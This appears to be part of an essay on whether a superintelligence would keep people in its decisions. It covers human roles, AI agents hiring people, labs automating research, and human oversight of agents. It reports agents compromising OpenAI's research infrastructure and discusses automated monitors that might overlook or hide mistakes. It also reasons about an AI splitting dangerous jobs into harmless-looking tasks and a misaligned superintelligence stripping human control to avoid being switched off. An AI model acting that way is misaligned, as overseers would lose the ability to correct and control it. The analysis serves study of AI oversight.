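How strongly legitimacy protects human decisions depends on why legitimacy matters. If people simply like having human judges, a superintelligence could weigh that preference against other concerns, such as wrongful convictions. It might also expect the preference to fade as people got used to machine judges, or persuade them to give it up. But if people have a right to govern themselves, the superintelligence should not trade off their wish to decide or try to change it. An aligned system that respected this right would leave some decisions to people even when it thought they were mistaken.

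People may also distrust a decision because they cannot tell how the machine reached it. Tessler and colleagues warn that the opacity and unpredictability of language models can undermine the legitimacy of their output. They recommend designing the system around principles of fairness and inspecting its inner workings with tools to check that it follows them. In the Habermas Machine, people can inspect the rule for counting votes, but the predicted votes come from a model that is much harder to understand. A superintelligence could probably explain itself better than today's models can, but its explanations would not help much if people had to take them on trust.

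Another advantage of public decisions over private predictions is that they let people learn what everyone else thinks. According to the Harvard Gazette, Weyl calls this common knowledge and illustrates it with the emperor's new clothes. Everybody can see that the emperor is naked, but they don't know that the others see it until a child laughs. Similarly, a superintelligence might know that 80% of a town would save water during a drought if their neighbours did, but the residents might keep watering their lawns because they expected others to cheat. A public meeting could change that, and so might an announcement by the superintelligence, if the residents believed it.

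The claim that a superintelligence would give people a part in its decisions is strongest when the system is aligned and the people it serves want to decide, or have a right to. In that case, the claim doesn't depend on people making the decisions better, which is the reason its advocates usually give.

### A network of people and machines

The remaining possibility is that the superintelligence includes people, rather than being a separate machine. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen uses "global brain" for the intelligent network that the world's people form with the technologies that store their knowledge and connect them. He traces the idea through earlier writers, including the philosopher Herbert Spencer and the novelist H. G. Wells.

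Heylighen argued in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) that superhuman intelligence can arise only in a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies. In his view, intelligence depends on constant, detailed interaction with the world through senses and movement. The network's members already interact with the world in this way, whereas an isolated computer could not become superintelligent by thinking alone.

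Weyl reaches a similar view because he defines superintelligence broadly, to include markets and democracies as well as corporations. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute, he told a lecture audience that "we are the superintelligence". He wants AI to help people in such institutions think together. One of his models is a platform in Taiwan that sorts users by viewpoint and highlights posts that people on different sides agree with.

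According to Harvard Gazette, he thinks AI needs people because digital systems that are separate from people lack the feedback that would keep them stable, and are less useful because they have no place in how people work. This is a reasonable criticism of many current products, but a superintelligence could get much of its feedback from instruments. It would need feedback from people mainly about how they were doing, which matters most to a system that cares about them.

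Weyl also co-wrote an earlier critique, *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), as did James Evans, who later co-wrote *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. The 2021 paper objects to three aims it finds in leading AI laboratories: surpassing people, working without human input, and, as a result, concentrating money and decisions in a few hands. It notes that Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI's development of GPT-3 in one year, with a staff of about 150. It estimates that this was roughly as much money per employee as the Soviet state planning agency directed in 1975. The paper favors more support for projects such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy, which use technology to help large numbers of people cooperate.

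Siddarth and colleagues back this up with evidence of slower productivity growth and of workers receiving a smaller share of income, which they attribute partly to automation. But they acknowledge that the automation of that period did not rely on the tools people now call AI, so we can infer little from this evidence about advanced AI and even less about superintelligence. Helbing (2015), in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution*, similarly prefers distributed collective intelligence to a few very powerful superintelligences that people might be unable to control. He argues that systems trained on past data are bad at predicting sudden changes in society, and that participation has economic advantages as well as moral ones. Both works are mainly about what people should build, and Helbing's concern about control makes sense only if somebody could build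 a central superintelligence.

Other social scientists regard language models as a social technology, comparable to markets and bureaucracies. A language model reduces an enormous amount of human writing to patterns anyone can consult, much as the price of tin reduces a great deal of information about tin to one number. On this view, someone who asks a model for advice draws indirectly on the people whose writing trained it, and the model has no aims of its own that could lead it to include or exclude them.

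Any such summary leaves things out, and some people lose more from this than others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades allowed merchants to buy grain without inspecting it. Grain elevator owners mixed good grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a better grade, and farmers felt cheated. Language models tend to handle common cases better than rare ones. A city that used one to summarise ten thousand comments on a new bus route might miss the only one that mentioned a weak bridge. That is a good reason to keep people involved in how institutions use today's models, but a superintelligence with goals of its own would be more than a technology for connecting people.

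Like Weyl's definition, the network view makes the answer yes from the start, so it does not address what a system far more capable than people would choose. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, expects increasingly capable AI systems to link users, cloud platforms and connected devices into one or more global brains, and she thinks these networks will develop their own goals. People could then belong to a superintelligence without choosing its direction or sharing its goals.

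### Whether the machines would outgrow the people

A network that starts with people may not keep them. Suppose people and machines each do half of a network's thinking today. If the machines' capacity doubles every year and the people's stays the same, people will do about 0.1% of the thinking after ten years (1/1,025). A small group can still have influence if the rules give it some, as the law does for judges, but a network that had outgrown its human members might be able to change its rules.

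The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, gives a reason to doubt that such a network would need people. He replies to Heylighen that if intelligence requires a body and a culture, "AI can simply build them in". A robot could have its own senses and live among other intelligent machines. Developers could also simulate a physical and cultural environment, though Chalmers accepts that this might take more computing power than simulating a brain alone. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values might slow the growth of machine intelligence, because values need a rich environment to develop, but Chalmers answers that an AI with such an environment would not be held back in this way.

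Heylighen could reply that machines have learned most of their culture from people. By 2026, he credited language models with remarkable intelligence and attributed their grasp of what is relevant to the human writing they had learned from. This supports his view that intelligence grows out of human society, but it doesn't show that people have to remain part of the process, because a model can keep what it has learned from them.

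Weyl's examples have the same weakness. Every corporation so far has combined human minds because it needed people, but Genewein and colleagues describe corporations that AI agents could run entirely by themselves. If a company replaced its accountants with software one year, its engineers the next and its directors the year after, it might become more capable with every step, and it could still be called a collective intelligence after the last person left.

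## What would people do in such a system, and would it protect them?

Even if a superintelligence kept people in its system, they might have very little to do or very little say. The last of the four steps is that inclusion gives people a role worth having. Whether it does depends on what the role is, how long the system needs people to fill it, and who can end the arrangement.

### Five roles in a water supply

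Suppose a superintelligence runs a city's water supply. It could involve the residents in at least five ways, which the table lists from the least power to the most:

| Role | Example | What the system gains | What people gain | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed source of data | Meters record when each household uses water | Better forecasts of demand | Perhaps a better service | The system, and residents if they can refuse a meter |
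| Paid informant or helper | A resident reports a leak and a plumber repairs it | Facts and labour it can't get more cheaply | Money | Either side |
| Adviser | A panel of residents compares a hosepipe ban with higher bills | Views it might have overlooked | A chance to influence the decision | Either side |
| Independent checker | A chemist tests the water and publishes the results | Warnings about its mistakes, and public trust | Protection from those mistakes | Whoever appoints and pays the chemist |
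| Holder of decision rights | An elected board decides whether to flood a valley for a reservoir | Decisions that residents are more likely to accept | Control over the result | Whoever can change the law or ignore it |

The chemist is useful as a check only if the superintelligence cannot dismiss her. If it could replace her after a bad result, she would have a reason to report good ones. The board has a similar weakness. If the superintelligence controls the pumps and nobody can overrule it, it can take away the board's power to decide, even if the law gives the board that right.

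More power doesn't always mean a better life. A household may live very comfortably while supplying only meter readings, and a plumber who is free to resign at any time may not be able to afford to lose the income.

### AI agents that hire people

AI agents already employ people, mainly for physical work. Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI can run businesses, has a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Fortune (2026) reports that when a café in the same project needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers.

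One dismissal at the shop suggests that people make some of the decisions there, although Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes the project as having no human decision-makers. Luna, the shop's AI manager, had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. For months it responded to a worker's repeated lateness with warnings and extra training. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

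The shop's workers are useful to Luna, but their protection comes from Andon Labs, which is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. They therefore have the same rights as other employees, whatever Luna decides.

People who take single jobs from AI agents have less security. RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets agents advertise tasks for people. Semafor reports that the site has more than 11,000 advertisements, including one offering $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. One agent that was helping to run a convention paid somebody to deliver more beer when it was running low. But the advertisements don't guarantee paid work. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing in two days on the site soon after it opened.

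Some of this work may last only until machines have learned enough from it. Rentahuman lists recording household chores for robot training among the jobs it has handled. Someone who films herself folding shirts is paid once, even though the recording may help a robot fold shirts for years.

A system's need for helpers can also put other people in danger. Semafor notes that AI safety activists have long worried that an AI without a body could still do great harm by paying people to act for it. Helpers could guard against this by refusing, but a machine could divide a dangerous job into small tasks that each looked harmless.

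### What people still do in AI research

AI companies' own research shows how people's roles change as machines become more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of this in September 2026. Both companies sell the models they describe and have reasons to show rapid progress while reassuring the public that people remain in charge.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system.

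By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, its agents had run for fewer total hours than its people worked. These figures measure time, so an agent that runs for eight hours without making progress still counts as a full day's work.

People also intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. That figure does not show how many of those tasks would have failed without help, because an intervention could have been anything from correcting a fundamental mistake to telling the agent which file to open.

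OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six kinds of work: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Very little of the output was high-level planning, which fits OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence, since a researcher could write one sentence to cancel a project that produced a million lines of code.

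Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI to measure how much of the work its Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, and at AL5 it does not need a person.

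In August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4, and more than 90% was at AL3 or AL4. None of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. Mint reports that the AL4 share was below 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1% in March. By either account, a large part of the work moved from close direction to supervision within about half a year.

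People's remaining advantage seems to be choosing what to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. Anthropic compares this to a career, in which a new employee might fix a broken button, a more experienced one might find out why a network is slow, and a senior one might decide what the team should build next.

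That advantage may not last either. After testing whether Claude could operate a robot, Anthropic described a pattern it had also seen in cybersecurity: models first help people, then people help models, and finally models can do most of the work themselves. Claude had not reached the last stage in the robot tests, since it still struggled to move a beach ball precisely. Two fields are not enough to show a general rule, but the pattern is much like what happened when people and computers played chess together.

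### Checking the machines

As machines do more of the work, checking it takes up a larger share of people's time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose a project needs 60 hours of writing code and 40 hours of review. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 46, and review takes up 87% of it. The company then has a strong reason to speed up the review or skip it. People may face the most pressure to give up checking when it is the last important work they do.

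Machines already do most of the routine monitoring. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and that an automated monitor examined every action before an agent carried it out. The monitor blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system checks what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach people.

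This may be a sensible way to use scarce human attention, but people see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and machines choose which ones. If the machines overlooked a kind of mistake, or hid it, people might never know. People could protect themselves by also reading some transcripts chosen at random, including ones that no machine had flagged.

Outside checkers can disagree with a company in public. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in February. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the automation of AI research. METR objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey about AI use that had a small sample and poorly designed questions, and that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

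Such reviews depend on what the company lets outsiders see. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own employees'. That would help, but a company can ask evaluators to leave unless a contract or law prevents it.

The right to stop a system can be hard to use effectively. OpenAI reports that it paused some training in the summer after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it placed stricter security rules on a new model called Astra. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra models in the training that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed, so the total hardly changed.

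### What keeps human input valuable

People are useful as advisers and checkers only if they know something the machine doesn't, or make different mistakes. Relying on the machine could weaken this advantage.

When the crowd estimated the railway's passengers, the correlation between its errors and the machine's was 0.2. The best weight for the crowd's estimate was 0.24, which cut the machine's error variance by 16%. If the correlation rose to 0.5 and nothing else changed, the best weight would fall to about 0.11 and the reduction in error variance to about 2%.

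Reading the machine's answer first might do less damage than this. Suppose people would have estimated 25,000 passengers on their own, but after seeing the machine's estimate of 20,000, they move halfway towards it and say 22,500. If the machine knew that people move halfway, it could work back to 25,000. It could also ask for their estimates before showing them its own. It would lose the information only if people stopped forming their own estimates, or if it persuaded them so thoroughly that they could no longer say what they had thought before.

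Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that reliable AI gives people less reason to understand things. An engineer might believe that a bridge is safe because she has followed the calculation, or because the program that did it is almost always right. Her belief may be true either way, but only following the calculation helps her notice when the program is wrong. By this argument, a superintelligence would harm human understanding more than today's models do, because it would so rarely be wrong.

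This argument is philosophical and doesn't measure how much people understand. Hila also claims that language models only pass on information that people have already justified. That claim fits AI in general less well, since Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give examples of AI finding patterns no person could have listed, as in predicting protein structures. But people can stop learning whether or not the machine's knowledge came from them.

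OpenAI's account includes a small sign of how habits might change. Several teams held regular sessions to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents got better at solving problems with experiments, and one team stopped holding its sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in a main technical help channel. The change probably saved a lot of time, and it does not show that anybody knew less. But people who help colleagues learn what keeps going wrong, and they may lose that knowledge when the questions go to an agent. New researchers may find it harder to develop the judgement of a senior researcher if agents take over the simpler tasks that used to train them.

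Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly warn that centralised economic power can weaken people's incentives to develop their own skills and knowledge. Suppose a farmer could spend $200 worth of time learning how her soil drains. Without a superintelligence, this would raise her income by $300, so she would do it. If the machine's advice already gave her most of that benefit, learning might add only $50, so she would not. But if her discovery would also have made the machine's advice worth $2 more to each of 500 other farms, she and the other farms together miss out on $850 ($50 + $1,000 − $200).

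Varied experience may disappear in a similar way. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* that people learn different things because they have different goals, make different friends and follow different paths. If every farmer in a valley plants the wheat the machine recommends, nobody finds out how the other varieties would have done in an unusually wet year.

### Would a superintelligence protect these conditions?

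A superintelligence that needed human knowledge could pay people to keep producing it. An extra $160 would make learning worthwhile for the farmer, since she would then gain $210 for $200 worth of time. The superintelligence would have to guess which learning would be useful, but it would probably guess better than most governments do when they fund research.

A single superintelligence would have a stronger reason to keep people learning than several competing ones would. If one machine advised all the farms, it would bear the whole loss when farmers stopped learning. If ten machines competed for customers, each would gain from giving farmers quick answers, while all ten would share the later loss of knowledge. In this respect, a decentralised system could be worse for human knowledge than a centralised one.

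A superintelligence could also protect human knowledge without protecting everybody's freedom. If it were misaligned but wanted independent opinions, it could keep a few thousand people away from its advice and consult them. It could stop them from using AI, as researchers withhold a drug from a control group. Their opinions would remain independent of its own, but they would have no control over their lives.

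An aligned superintelligence would have a better reason to help people keep thinking for themselves. It would want to know if it had misunderstood them, and people who had learned all their opinions from it would be poor judges of that. But it would also want to help people who asked, and a student who asks for the answer to a problem may not want to work it out herself. The superintelligence could offer her a hint first and let her choose, but if most students always chose the answer, it would have to decide how much their understanding mattered compared with their wishes.

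### Does being needed give people power?

Drago and Laine, among others, argue that people are safer when powerful institutions need them. If AI could do all human work, governments and companies might no longer depend on ordinary people and so have less reason to look after them. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the idea that a government that lives on oil revenue needs less from its citizens and may treat them worse.

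A similar argument, known as gradual disempowerment, is that people could lose power even if no machine seized it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. If AI replaced people in these roles one at a time, each replacement might look reasonable, but people could end up with little influence over institutions that no longer needed them.

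Both arguments imply that being needed gives people some protection. But their bargaining power depends on what it would cost to replace them, not just on how useful they are. Suppose 100 inspectors at a port do work worth $20 million a year to a superintelligence, and robots could do it equally well for $6 million. The inspectors can get at most $60,000 each, because the superintelligence would use robots rather than pay more. If the robots' cost falls to $2 million, the limit falls to $20,000 each, although the inspections are worth as much as before. An inspector who needs $30,000 to live on could then no longer make a living from the work.

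The inspectors would have more power if no robots existed yet. A strike could cost the machine up to $40 million if building robots took two years and almost all the inspectors joined. But a machine that expected a strike would have a reason to start building robots early, even if they cost more than the inspectors' wages. If the inspectors used their bargaining power, they could therefore lose it sooner. A machine that could force the inspectors to work would not need to bargain.

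Drago and Laine hope that tacit knowledge will keep people relevant, partly because people have often resisted governments that tried to watch and plan everything they did. They propose AI that each person owns and trains on their own knowledge, so that it makes people more capable instead of replacing them. They planned to develop such tools, so they had an interest in the idea's success.

Training a tool on someone's knowledge also makes that knowledge easier to copy. A carpenter whose AI has learned how she chooses timber is safe only while nobody else can get access to it. Drago and Laine expect such tools to do more and more of the work, and eventually to act as agents for their owners. By then, people's security would come mainly from owning the agents, and ownership would protect them only if a superintelligence respected property rights and the law.

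Drago and Laine also concede that a superintelligence could take over the world without being able to run it well, as many governments have ruled badly for a long time. This is a serious problem for any argument that being useful protects people. Getting rid of people might make an economy work much worse, but a superintelligence could still accept that loss if it thought people might switch it off.

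People could also make themselves necessary by law. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to rules that require human oversight in finance, health, transport and criminal justice, and to professional licences for pilots, physicians and engineers. They also note that people may want a human in some roles, such as therapist or sports coach, even where no law requires one. A company that uses AI today has to obey such laws or risk punishment, but they would restrain a superintelligence only if it accepted them or if people could still enforce them.

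### Horses again

*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, responds to the hope that people might survive as horses did. It reports that the horse population fell by more than 80% from a peak around 1910, and points out that an equal fall in the human population would be the worst disaster in human history. The horses that remained were useful for some farm work and sport, or belonged to people fond of them. If someone had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride, even fewer would have survived.

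By this reasoning, people would be protected only if they remained useful to a superintelligence or it cared about them. The supplement rules out the possibility that people would remain useful, and considers a caring superintelligence unlikely if developers race to build one.

People have advantages that horses lacked when engines replaced them. Horses didn't own the farms, vote on traffic laws or build the engines, whereas people own the computers that AI runs on and can still refuse to build more. These advantages give people time to make rules, but they are not permanent. People will gradually lose them if they let machines run the power stations, the courts and the armies.

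### Survival, welfare and control

"Protection" can mean that people survive, that they live well, or that they control what happens to them. A role in the system might secure one of these without the others. In the forum joke about "truth farms", machines depend heavily on people and keep them alive, but give them miserable lives. People could also live well under machine rule without having any control, or keep control but govern themselves badly and live in poverty.

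Being useful can even make people's lives worse. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* made this point with factory-farmed chickens, but *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a more hopeful conclusion from farm animals. It argues that they suffer as a side effect of extracting something valuable from them, and that a fully developed superintelligence would have no such reason to give people bad lives because it would have no use for them. If the superintelligence cared about people even slightly, it could let them live very well on a tiny share of the universe's resources, though they would permanently lose control of almost everything else.

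The argument depends on that slight care. The post suggests that training on human writing might provide it, much as most people would not want an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if they could save it safely and with few resources. One commenter objected, using a comparison from Yudkowsky. Leaving enough sunlight for the Earth might take as small a share of a superintelligence's wealth as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's, but billionaires do not give that much to everyone who could use it. The post's author replied that people do give money to many causes, and that humanity as a whole would be an unusually prominent one.

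Humanity could survive in some sense even if everyone alive today died. The author accepted that a very stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and records of human culture. A superintelligence that wanted only a future supply of human opinions might find this acceptable.

Control can also be personal or collective. The post argues that people could still make their own decisions in a world managed by a superintelligence, just as they can choose how to live while obeying the laws of physics. Someone might choose her work, friends and home but have no influence over how many resources humanity received. That might be a good life for many people, but it would depend on the superintelligence continuing to want them to have it.

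The water board's right to decide on the reservoir would protect residents from a superintelligence that would flood the valley for its own purposes, but only if it could not open the dam without the board's approval. A misaligned superintelligence would have strong reason to remove the board's control, so people would have to secure that control before the system was powerful enough to remove it. An aligned one might leave the board in control in case it was wrong about what residents wanted.
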